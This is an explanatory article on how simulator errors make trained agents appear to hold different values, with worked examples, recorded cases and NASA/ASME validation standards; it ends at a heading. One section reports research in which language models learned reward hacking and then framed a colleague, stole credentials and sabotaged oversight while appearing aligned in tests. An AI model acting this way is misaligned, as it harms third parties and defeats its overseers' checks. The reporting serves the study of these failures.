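# How simulator errors change the values a trained agent appears to hold

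## How a simulator error can look like a value

Engineers often train robots, driving software and other artificial agents in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real environment, because practice there is fast, inexpensive and safe. No simulator matches reality exactly, so an agent trained in one learns to act well under rules that are partly wrong. People usually notice the mismatch as poor performance, such as when a walking robot that was steady in simulation falls over on gravel. The mismatch can also make an agent appear to have bad priorities. For example, designers may set a stiff penalty for collisions but train a robot in a simulator where crowds part too easily. If the robot then pushes through a real crowd to save three minutes, its designers will seem to have cared little about safety.

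Most research on simulators concerns performance, or how far engineers can rely on a simulated result, and rarely mentions values. An argument from this research can fail when someone extends it to values, even if it holds in its original setting.

### Agents, rewards and simulators

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training discussed here, the agent tries actions, a scoring rule turns the results into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The reward determines how much each outcome counts relative to the others. If a collision loses 20 points and each minute of delay loses 1, the designers have made a collision as bad as 20 minutes of delay, and a well-trained agent will accept a delay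 of up to 20 minutes to avoid a certain collision. An agent's tradeoff between two goods is how much of one it gives up for the other. The dynamics are the rules that give the probability of each next state after each action, such as the chance that someone steps in front of a moving robot.

The standard formal object is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ the dynamics, $R(s, a)$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

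$$J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the histories that $\pi$ and $T$ produce together. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) uses this five-part definition. (Real robots see the state only through noisy sensors, and there is a version of the definition with observations added, but nothing below depends on it.) The subscript on $J$ is the part to watch. The dynamics sit inside the expectation, so the same reward can favour one policy under one $T$ and a different policy under another.

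A simulator uses some $T_{\text{sim}}$ in place of the true $T_{\text{real}}$, and a difference between the two is a fidelity error. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many sources of such errors, including bodies that bend in reality but stay rigid in software, friction values that are hard to measure well, and batteries whose voltage drops under load. It also lists people, whom programmers typically simulate as simplified agents with preset motion patterns. A policy can exploit errors in those patterns.

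To study the effect in isolation, researchers often assume that the simulated and real worlds differ only in their dynamics. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) make this assumption in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, using one reward function for both worlds. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses the same setting in experiments that perturb gravity, friction and the lengths of body parts. The assumption is convenient for thinking about values because it holds the designers' stated priorities constant.

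The risk arises when engineers deploy a policy they trained in a simulator. Nan Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, calls this kind of simulator a "digital twin" and distinguishes it from a "vibe simulator", a rough sandbox for debugging the training pipeline. Engineers discard the policy trained in the sandbox and train the real one on real data, so the sandbox's errors don't pass directly into the agent's tradeoffs.

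### What "value" may mean

Someone who says that a robot "values safety" may mean the reward used in training. The designers wrote this reward, and anyone with access to the code can look it up. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call it the base objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

Or the speaker may have inferred the robot's values from watching it. An agent's apparent values are the reward or priorities that an observer infers from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this systematically, working backwards from behaviour to reward, given assumed dynamics and an assumed link between reward and behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues define a "behavioral objective" as whatever a perfect version of this technique would recover. They point out that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, namely behaving like a bottle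 cap. So the fact that a reward fits an agent's behaviour is weak evidence that the agent pursues anything.

The speaker may also mean a disposition that the agent carries into new settings. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to the doors or to the red objects, and its training record fits both. If an agent searches for plans that score well on some internal objective, they call that objective the mesa-objective. Many policies have no such objective, and "disposition" is meant to cover those too. An Alignment Forum post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the same point about motivation, that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on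 what drove it.

These three can agree, and designers hope they will. A simulator error is one way to pull them apart.

### A delivery robot

A robot carries parcels across a hospital. It gets 10 points per delivery and loses 1 per minute and 20 each time it bumps into a person. A short route takes 2 minutes and goes through a busy corridor, where the robot bumps into someone with probability $p$. A long route takes 5 minutes and is empty. Without discounting, the short route earns $10 - 2 - 20p = 8 - 20p$ points on average, and the long route earns $10 - 5 = 5$. The short route is better when $8 - 20p > 5$, or when $p$ is below 0.15.

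In the simulator $p$ is 0.05, but in the hospital it is 0.30, perhaps because the simulated nurses step aside more promptly than real ones. The short route is worth an average of 7 points in the simulator and the long one 5, so the robot learns to take the short route. In the hospital the short route is worth an average of only 2 points, so the robot earns 3 points less per trip than it would on the long route, and it hits somebody on three trips in ten.

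Now suppose an observer who doesn't know the bump price wants to work it out from the robot's choice. Call the unknown price $c$. The observer knows the travel times and the price of a minute, and assumes that the robot has picked the better route for the world it is in. The short route is then better when $8 - cp > 5$, which means when $c$ is below $3/p$. (The 10 points for delivery cancel, so the choice of route carries no information about them.)

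In the hospital, with $p = 0.30$, the observer concludes that the robot's penalty for a bump is below 10. The designers set it at 20. The robot therefore appears to care less than half as much about bumps as they intended, even though nobody rewarded it for carelessness.

In the flawed simulator, with $p = 0.05$, the same choice fits any price below 60, including the true price of 20. A safety team that ran this test would see the robot behave just as one with the intended priorities should, and would have no reason to look further. The test can't reveal the simulator's error because it contains the same error.

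The reverse can also happen. A robot trained with the correct $p = 0.30$ takes the long route. In the flawed simulator, that route makes sense only if $c$ is above 60, so a robot judged there seems to weigh a bump at more than three times the true figure. An observer might call it timid and retrain it, which would make it worse.

| Bump probability in training | Bump probability in the test | Route taken | Inferred bump price | Fits the true price of 20? |
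|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (flawed simulator) | 0.05 (flawed simulator) | Short | Below 60 | Yes |
| 0.05 (flawed simulator) | 0.30 (reality) | Short | Below 10 | No |
| 0.30 (correct simulator) | 0.30 (reality) | Long | Above 10 | Yes |
| 0.30 (correct simulator) | 0.05 (flawed simulator) | Long | Above 60 | No |

The inference comes out right whenever training and test use the same dynamics, whether or not those dynamics are true.

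All four rows assume that the policy is fixed after training. The robot doesn't learn on the job, and its policy doesn't make it change routes after a run of bumps. If it kept learning in the hospital, it would eventually switch to the long route and the second row would disappear. The assumption is common for deployed systems, and Hubinger and colleagues note that under it, an agent's actions no longer depend directly on the training objective once training ends. The 20-point penalty therefore can't correct the robot when the corridor turns out to be more crowded than it was in the simulator.

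A mismatch misleads the observer only if the simulated and real values of $p$ fall on opposite sides of the 0.15 threshold. If the real bump rate were 0.12, the short route would still be better, and the observer would correctly infer a price below 25. A very small error can cross the threshold, such as 0.14 in the simulator and 0.16 in reality, but the observer would then infer a price below 18.75, which is only slightly wrong.

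More testing in the same simulator makes the problem harder to see. Suppose the test offers many routes that differ in length and in how many busy corridors they cross, and the robot chooses among them as it was trained to. A robot trained at $p = 0.05$ gives each busy corridor a penalty of $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ point, equivalent to one minute. An observer in the simulator divides 1 by 0.05 and infers a penalty of exactly 20. An observer in the hospital divides 1 by 0.30 and gets about 3.3. Every extra simulated trial makes the first observer more confident in a figure that correctly describes the training reward but is useless for predicting how the robot will treat people. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) has a rule for physical evidence that applies loosely here: "trials used to select a policy cannot certify it." The monograph is about success rates and the reuse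 of real data. The robot's case is worse, because even new simulated trials would have the same $p$.

The performance gap, the usual measure of sim-to-real problems, can also miss this kind of error. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as the difference in a given policy's expected reward between the two environments, and distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the environments themselves. For the robot that takes the short route, the performance gap is 5 points (7 in the simulator, 2 in the hospital), which anyone measuring it would notice. The robot that takes the long route earns 5 points in both environments, so its performance gap is zero, even though the flawed simulator makes it look three times as cautious as it is.

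Researchers studying human demonstrators have observed the same mechanism. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, argue that actions which look poor in the real world may be near-optimal under the dynamics the person assumes. In a simulated grid world, a standard inference method failed to recover the reward when it assumed the demonstrator knew the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used an estimate of the dynamics the demonstrator assumed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a case closer to the delivery robot. Their grid world has a 30% chance of a slip in an unintended direction, a distant goal beyond some lava, and a safer stopping point nearby with a smaller prize. A demonstrator who underestimates the chance of a slip heads for the goal even when the stopping point is much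 closer. The more the demonstrator underestimated that chance, the more the inferred reward differed from the true one.

Both papers are about people with mistaken beliefs, so applying their results to trained agents is an extension, though it seems a fairly safe one. The argument requires only that the delivery robot's policy be near-optimal for the simulator's dynamics, so the robot need not contain any belief about nurses. The argument also suggests a fix in principle, since an observer in the hospital who knew that training used $p = 0.05$ could put that number into $3/p$, get "below 60", and stop attributing the problem to the reward.

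These results don't show what the robot will carry into a new setting. It may have learned something like "take the shortest path", or it may compare expected penalties, counting 20 points per bump, with a mistaken estimate of the bump rate. Both versions behave identically in the simulator and in this hospital, so the four rows in the table can't distinguish them. They would behave differently in a building where the short route has a bump rate of 0.50 and both receive that figure as an input. The first would still take the short route, averaging −2 points, and the second would take the long one. The first version has a bad disposition, while the second has a good one but was working from bad information in the hospital.

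### Wrong dynamics and wrong reward

Another explanation for a reckless robot is that its designers wrote the reward badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers pick a reward that works in the training scenarios they have in mind, and the same reward then produces behavior nobody wanted when the agent meets a new scenario. If the hospital's designers had set the bump penalty at 5, the robot would take the short route even with a perfect simulator, since $8 - 5 \times 0.30 = 6.5$ is more than the long route's 5. To someone in the corridor, it would look exactly like the robot with the right penalty and the wrong simulator.

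The two faults look alike because the penalty for a bump and the probability of a bump enter the calculation only as a product. Eysenbach and colleagues use this by adjusting the reward instead of correcting the simulator's dynamics. They penalise transitions that are likely in the simulator but unlikely in the target environment, and prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal for the target, provided that the target's best policy earns about as much in both. A cruder way to fix the delivery robot would be to keep the flawed simulator and raise the bump penalty above 60. But the robot would then apply the inflated penalty even where the simulator is accurate. In a building where the true and simulated bump rates are both 0.10, it would take the long route for 5 points when the short one is worth 6.

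Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, draw a parallel between exploiting a flawed simulator and exploiting a flawed reward. In both cases, the agent is optimising an imperfect stand-in for what people care about. When both flaws are present, the error in a policy's predicted total reward is at most the sum of a reward term and a dynamics term, and the dynamics term has an extra factor that grows as the agent looks further ahead. In a long task, a slightly wrong transition rule may therefore do more damage than a slightly wrong reward.

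The faults look alike but need different repairs, and someone with the right records can usually tell them apart. *Physical AI* gives a test for each. To check the dynamics, engineers run the same commands in simulation and on the hardware and compare the responses. To check the objective, they compare what the simulator counts as success with physical outcomes, looking for cases such as a part that goes in to the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture. In the hospital, the first test means counting bumps. The simulator predicts about 5 in a hundred trips down the busy corridor, but the actual number is about 30. If the counts had matched, engineers would suspect the reward instead.

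Some cases mix errors about dynamics with errors about reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that people's beliefs about how to reach their goals often distort the rewards they write. Suppose a designer believes the busy corridor is quick and harmless and adds a 4-point bonus for using it. Even with perfect dynamics, the short route now scores 6 against 5, and the robot bumps people because the designer's false belief about dynamics is built into the reward. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes the reverse problem, in which errors in the model create problems for the reward. A flawed model can generate states that never occur in reality, such as a garbled frame in a video game, and it isn't clear what reward such a state should get. In that case, even a "perfect" reward function can lead to catastrophic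 planning failures.

The fault is easy to find in the delivery robot example because all the numbers are given. In practice nobody knows the real $p$ for every corridor, which is a large part of why people use simulators, and a safety team may have only the simulated test as evidence. The main views differ on what must be true of the simulator, or of the agent, before behaviour in that test counts as good evidence of the agent's values.

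## Recorded cases of simulator errors shaping behaviour

The delivery robot is hypothetical, but engineers have recorded trained agents behaving oddly because a simulator got some rule of the world wrong. People who disagree about what simulated tests can prove still accept these cases. The engineers were studying performance, so any conclusion about an agent's priorities goes beyond theirs.

### What happens after a crash

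In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to drive cars in GPUDrive, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Many copies of the policy drive at once, each treating the others as traffic. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination within nine seconds and loses 0.75 each time it hits another car or leaves the road.

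Somebody also has to choose what happens to a car after it crashes. In GPUDrive, it can keep driving, disappear, or stop. The researchers call stopping the most realistic option, but they let crashed cars keep driving in their own experiments.

Whether crashed cars drive on or disappear changes how many points a car loses by crashing. If they drive on, a car that hits one other car and still arrives finishes with 0.25 points (ignoring discounting), which is more than the 0 it would get for staying put. If they disappear without losing points, as the researchers describe that option, a crashed car loses only its chance of arriving. A car with a 90% chance gives up an expected 0.9 points. A car that is almost out of time and has a 10% chance gives up only 0.1, so it has little reason to avoid even a very risky gap, and an onlooker would probably call it reckless. These figures are calculated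 from the reward, and nobody measured them.

Cornelisse and colleagues do report a failure in the other direction. When cars keep driving after a crash and are penalised for every collision, they can learn to freeze. Early in training the cars drive at random, so they hit things far more often than they reach their destinations. The policy's estimate of future reward becomes too pessimistic, and training suppresses actions such as accelerating. The cars end up sitting safely still on the road. An onlooker would think that they dreaded collisions and would estimate the penalty for one at far above 0.75.

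Knowing the simulator's rules made it possible to correct the inference about the delivery robot, but it wouldn't help with a frozen car. The correction assumed a policy that scores well under the simulator's rules, and a frozen car scores badly because it would score higher by driving. The researchers recommend more random exploration early in training. They present all this as qualitative advice to later experimenters and give no figures comparing the three settings.

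The nine-second limit also affected how the cars drove. The finished policy did well, with a collision rate of 0.44% across 10,000 unfamiliar scenes. Among the worst failures, the researchers found cars with distant destinations trying to squeeze past others and through narrow lanes before time ran out. This looks like impatience, but it came from a time limit that real journeys don't have. The researchers also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, so if one of these cars ran a red light, it would be a mistake to conclude that it had chosen to break the law to save time.

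### A simulator with no falls in its data

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a neural network that other researchers had released for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands, so that a walking policy can be trained inside the predictions. Singh found that the released data file holds 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting, and contains no falls.

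Singh rebuilt the network, trained it on these data and then trained walking policies inside three of the rebuilt simulators. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. Singh also built a separate physics model of the robot by hand, and the same policies fell there in all 80 episodes. Walking was possible in that model, because the original researchers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. The physics model is also a simulation, so nobody has seen these policies fall on hardware.

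In the learned simulator, almost any penalty for falling would have had little effect, because the agent rarely fell there. At a fall rate of 0.2%, a penalty of 100 points per fall lowers the average episode score by 0.2 points. Someone who saw only the falls might conclude that the designers had not penalised falling at all.

The simulated scores did not predict the falls either. The three policies that always fell had scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in their own simulators. A policy trained in the originally released simulator scored 2.07 there but fell in 10% of episodes in the physics model. Singh traced the failures by comparing the policies' simulated states and commands with the recorded data. They lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from that data than those of the original researchers' policy. The simulators also predicted at most 12% of falls, even when given the true sequence of events up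 to less than 0.2 seconds beforehand.

The lack of falls in the training data is probably not the whole explanation. Singh generated 6 million new transitions, partly from policies that often fell and partly from random motion, and trained new simulators on them. Policies trained in these simulators still didn't walk. In one simulator, the policy learned to end each episode after a single step, which an onlooker might call self-destructive, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward it could get by walking. Singh attributed part of the failure to two mistakes in how the new simulators were trained.

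Other errors made the robot look timid. Singh also compressed the released simulator by deleting parts of its network. The policies trained in the two most damaged copies never fell in the physics model, because they stood still whatever the command. A safety test that counted falls would have ranked them first. The score Singh had chosen in advance ranked these two simulators third and fourth out of nine, so Singh added a separate score for walking.

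### Steering that costs nothing

A real car can't flip its wheels from full left to full right instantly, because the steering motor takes time, the car's weight has to shift, and the tyres resist. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, argue that racing simulators often leave these effects out, so reversing the steering has no penalty. Policies trained in these simulators learn to reverse the steering constantly, which makes real cars weave down the track.

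In simulation, the car's weaving has no penalty or benefit, so an observer can't infer the car's priorities from it. On a real track, weaving makes the car less stable. An observer who assumed that the car was driving as well as it could there would have to conclude that it likes weaving, or at least that it cares little about control.

Earlier researchers explained the weaving differently, as a known feature of time-optimal control, where the fastest solution often jumps between extremes. They penalised large or quick steering movements in general, which reduced the weaving but did not end it. Sivashangaran and colleagues instead subtract 2 points only when the steering goes from one full lock to the other in a single step. They report that this leaves performance in simulation unchanged and eliminates the weaving on a one-tenth-scale car. They reason that if weaving made the car faster,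 penalising it would have slowed the simulated car.

That is a good argument, but the cause is still an inference. A more direct test would be to add the steering motor's delay to the simulator and see whether the weaving disappears without any penalty.

The racing experiments also show how hard it is to infer a designer's priorities from a driving record. The main reward has no collision penalty, but a crash ends the run, so the car loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. At up to 5 points per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that loss can reach 500 points. Sivashangaran and colleagues also trained a version with an explicit 1-point penalty for crashing. On two unfamiliar simulated tracks, the car without the penalty finished all ten laps of each, while the car with it finished one lap of the first track and none of the second. An observer would probably guess wrong about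 which car had been trained with the penalty. The researchers say the penalty made the car too conservative. But adding 1 point to a loss of up to 500 should hardly change which policy is best, so the gap may be due more to chance variation in training.

### Bugs in the physics

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), for which researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get in. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the software let an agent push itself along even when its feet weren't on the ground. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had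 expected the agents to build forts but not to surf on boxes. Baker writes in the paper that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways.

Box surfing looks like a trick, and few people would infer a priority from it, but other exploits are easier to misread. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, describes an earlier version of the playground that had no edges. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, which could be mistaken for cowardice. Navigation agents in another simulator, Habitat, learned to slide along walls.

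In a StarCraft II experiment from the same collection, agents were trained to command troops in small battles. Their rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents had learned to leave the area the learned policy controlled. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently. Leaving was the simplest way to win, though to an onlooker the troops seem to be deserting.

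Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. Those movements don't stop the fireballs in the real game, so an agent that made them there would appear not to care about being hit.

Dharna and colleagues sort their stories by whether the flaw lay in the reward or in the environment, but they call the distinction fuzzy. They class the StarCraft case as an environment flaw because the researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the map's boundary. They say it would have counted as a reward flaw if the researchers had instead penalised agents for leaving the map. The delivery robot case is ambiguous in the same way, since either a higher bump penalty or a corrected bump rate would have changed the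 robot's route.

### Whether the disposition changes too

A faulty training environment may teach an agent only one bad habit, such as a car's weaving, but it might also change how the agent behaves in unrelated situations. The evidence for this broader effect comes from language models. Researchers train them on programming tasks whose automatic tests have loopholes, and some models learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

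Much of this work began with a result from Anthropic. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models which learned to hack Anthropic's production training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders have neither those environments nor the weights of Anthropic's Claude models, so Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, built an open version of the experiment. They trained freely available models on contest programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by exiting with a success code before the tests ran. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

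Most of the models learned to hack, but the effects on their other behaviour varied. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its role by framing a human colleague for a regulatory violation. After learning to hack with the loopholes described in its prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague 18% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model 27% of the time. A 120-billion-parameter model from another family barely changed. The highest rate was 71%, in a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the loopholes from specially written documents and also had them described in its prompt. Golechha and colleagues conclude that hacking sometimes led to egregious misconduct, but not consistently across models or tests. A LessWrong post, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, reports another negative result.

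Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the only way to pass was to cheat. Misconduct in unrelated scenarios rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never did. They then repeated the training with one change, a statement in the prompt that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior" in this case. The model still hacked, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

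The same loopholes and the same hacking led to different behaviour elsewhere depending on how the prompt framed the hacking, so the flaw in the environment can't be the whole cause. But the framing doesn't always help. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from it in their models. Teaching the model beforehand, through about 56,000 invented documents, that hacking is acceptable didn't help either. That model described hacking favourably when asked, and became more misaligned than the others once it learned to hack.

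In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained two copies of a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. One copy had a flawed grader and learned to exploit it, while the other had a stricter grader and almost never tried. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but on tests for deception about tool use and for sabotage of oversight, the first copy got worse during training and the second got better.

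In a later, larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing the systems as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no misconduct that would have earned a high reward. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking counts as a disposition because it carries over to new tasks, but a test without an obvious grader may never trigger it.

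These experiments are only partly about simulator errors. A programming task with broken tests resembles a flawed simulator because both can report success for behaviour that would fail in the real world, as happens with false successes in simulated shopping. But the racing simulator responds wrongly to an action, whereas a program that exits early runs just as it would on any computer, and the error is in the grader that rewards it. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a correct bump rate with the wrong bump penalty.

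Language models also start the training with a concept of cheating, and Jose and Stastny described the loopholes in the prompt. A racing policy trained only in a simulator has no information that real steering takes time, so it has no basis for classing a steering reversal as cheating. If the wider misconduct depends on how the model interprets the hacking, as the result with the reframed prompt suggests, an ordinary error in friction or crowd movement is unlikely to cause it. The risk seems greater for a language model that trains in a simulated world and can recognise the simulator's errors. Testing this would require keeping the reward correct and varying only the dynamics, which none of these experiments did.

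### The cases nobody noticed

People found all of these errors by noticing something odd or by looking for it. Many errors found this way are never published. Dharna and colleagues say that researchers mostly share such stories informally, and 16 of the 26 they collected were newly documented. An error that only slightly shifts a tradeoff would probably go unreported, as when a delivery robot takes the long route and earns the same 5 points in both worlds.

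Developers of language models have the same problem. Qi and colleagues say ordinary behavioural tests give very little sign that their model is misaligned. In an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

The published cases therefore can't show how common such errors are. These errors may be far more common than the literature suggests, or most simulator errors may be harmless and engineers may write up only the striking ones. To estimate the rate, we would also need to count the simulators that caused no trouble, and collections of anecdotes don't include that count. Singh comes closest. He trained policies in 33 simulators and reported both the failures and the successes, but all 33 simulated the same robot on flat ground.

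## The engineering view that a simulator is valid only for a stated use

Spacecraft engineers often have to rely on simulations because they can't test the real thing first. They and engineers in other fields have written standards for deciding how much to trust the results. Under these standards, a simulator is valid only for a stated use, over a stated range of conditions and to a stated accuracy.

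Every simulator is wrong about something, so whether it is accurate enough depends on what it is used for. The delivery robot's simulator might predict travel times to the second and still contain nurses who step aside too promptly. It would then be good evidence of when a parcel will arrive but poor evidence of how the robot will treat people. The standards don't discuss an agent's values, so using them to judge evidence about values extends them beyond what they cover.

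### The Columbia accident

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how badly the foam might have damaged the heat-resistant tiles. They had calibrated Crater on small pieces of debris, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later estimated that the foam had about 400 times the volume of those pieces.

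Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, because the program had overestimated damage in the tests with small debris. But they had no data showing that it would also overestimate the damage from something so much larger. (The fatal hole turned out to be in the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material.)

*Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, by Zang, Barth and colleagues, traces NASA's standard to this accident and to wider worries about simulation in critical decisions. Work on the standard began in May 2005, and NASA issued the first permanent version in July 2008. The current version is NASA-STD-7009B, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024).

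One of its 43 requirements fits the Crater case closely. Engineers must either keep a simulator within its permitted uses and tested range or attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how that might affect the results. Under this rule, engineers could still have run Crater on the foam, but they would have had to report the size mismatch along with the answer.

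### What engineers check

Verification means checking that a simulator correctly implements its own specification. If the specification for the hospital simulator says that nurses step aside within half a second, and the simulated nurses do, the simulator passes this check even if real nurses take two seconds. Validation means checking how accurately the simulator represents the real world for its intended use, so the real nurses' slower response would matter.

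NASA divides validation into two stages. In conceptual validation, engineers judge whether the design suits the question before running anything. In empirical validation, they compare the simulator's results with a referent, the data or knowledge they treat as the standard. The referent can be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulator. The last option is risky for the hospital because both simulators might use the same mistaken model of how people move.

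The domain of validation is the range of inputs over which a simulator's results agree with the referent. Each output can have its own domain, so the hospital simulator might be valid for travel times at any hour but valid for bumps only at night, when the corridors are quiet.

At the start of a project, engineers write down the simulator's intended use, including the decisions its results will inform. At the end of development, they turn this statement into a list of permissible uses, which also reflects the simulator's assumptions and tested range. Anyone who later wants to use the simulator describes the proposed use and compares it with that list. NASA calls this comparison a use assessment.

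Engineers also use sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to find out which ones change the results most. Results are robust if small changes in the inputs don't meaningfully alter them. The simulator should be sensitive to the same things as the real system. If real bump rates double at shift change and simulated ones hardly change, the simulator is missing something about crowds, even if its average bump rate is right.

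NASA grades validation evidence from 0 to 4. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the robot's bump rate, an example that does not come from NASA.

| Level | What validation requires | What it might mean for the bump rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs agree with measurements of the real system in its operating environment, across the full range of operation | Bump counts from this robot in this hospital, at every hour and crowd level it will meet |
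| 3 | All important outputs agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, across much of the range | Bump counts from this robot in a mock corridor with volunteers |
| 2 | Some important outputs agree with measurements of a representative system, at points within the range | Bump counts from a similar robot in some of these conditions |
| 1 | The design suits a clearly stated problem | Experts accept the crowd model, but nobody has counted bumps |
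| 0 | Insufficient evidence | No basis for judging |

At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed simulator can replace the measurements if it also meets the conditions for that level. A simulator that misses even one condition drops to the level below.

Validation is one of eleven factors that NASA grades in this way. Five concern how engineers built the simulator, and six concern how they used it. NASA now advises against combining the grades, whereas the 2008 edition required an overall score, according to Zang and colleagues. The newer advice seems right for the robot, because flawless code can't make up for having no data on real nurses, and an average would hide that gap.

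A safety team would probably be surprised that the use assessment gives a first use level 1 at best. To reach level 4, a proposed use must lie within the domain of validation and be nearly identical to earlier uses. Even if a hospital had relied on its simulator for years to schedule deliveries, the first use of it to infer what the robot cares about would get level 1 at best.

### What the standard leaves open

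NASA requires validation but sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own thresholds and reports whether it met them. Projects must also report the uncertainty in their results or state that no estimate is available. A team could therefore follow every rule and still rely on a poor simulator, as long as it told the people making the decision.

This choice was contested. Zang and colleagues report that project managers liked having the option to admit ignorance, while many researchers wanted to remove it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory supported the requirements but objected to the grading scale, because its managers preferred to see the raw data. Some engineers felt that the scale cast doubt on their competence. Contractors on the James Webb Space Telescope, which has essential features that nobody can test on the ground, were reluctant to have their grades shared.

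Following the standard seems to require modest extra money or time, judging by two space projects. Lockheed Martin estimated that it would add a few percent to modelling costs on the Orion spacecraft. The chief engineer for a test rocket, Ares I-X, needed about a day to read the standard, do the assessment and prepare a briefing. Both could draw on existing processes and data. A robotics team that had never counted bumps would also have to collect that data.

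### More rigour where mistakes cost more

A simulated spacecraft re-entry needs stronger evidence behind it than a simulated parcel schedule. NASA bases the rigour it expects on the harm a wrong decision could do and the simulator's influence on that decision, each graded on a five-level scale. Influence is highest when the simulation is the only evidence, and lowest when there is ample data from the real system. Projects with high grades on both are clear candidates for following NASA's whole simulation standard. Those in the middle can use their discretion, and those with low grades have no pressing need to follow it.

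If a simulated test were the only evidence about the delivery robot, even the risk of a bump causing a minor injury would put the case in the strictest band. If the hospital then ran a pilot and based its decision mainly on the results, with the simulation as supporting evidence, the same injury would fall in the most lenient band and a severe injury in the middle one. Real data can therefore lower the standard the simulator has to meet.

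The American Society of Mechanical Engineers takes a similar approach in V&V 40, its 2018 standard for computational models of medical devices. Engineers begin with the question they want to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its role in answering that question. They then judge the model's risk by combining its influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision, and use that risk to set how strong the evidence for the model must be. For example, the same model of how a pump damages blood cells would need stronger evidence if the pump were to stay in a patient for months than if surgeons used it for a few hours.

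NASA and V&V 40 differ mainly in who sets the scale. NASA gives each level a fixed definition and lets projects choose which level to reach. Under V&V 40, engineers define the gradations for each kind of evidence, which suits a field with many different kinds of devices but makes assessments harder to compare. Neither forbids high-stakes uses, but both ask for more evidence to support them.

### Virtual tests in the UN driving rules

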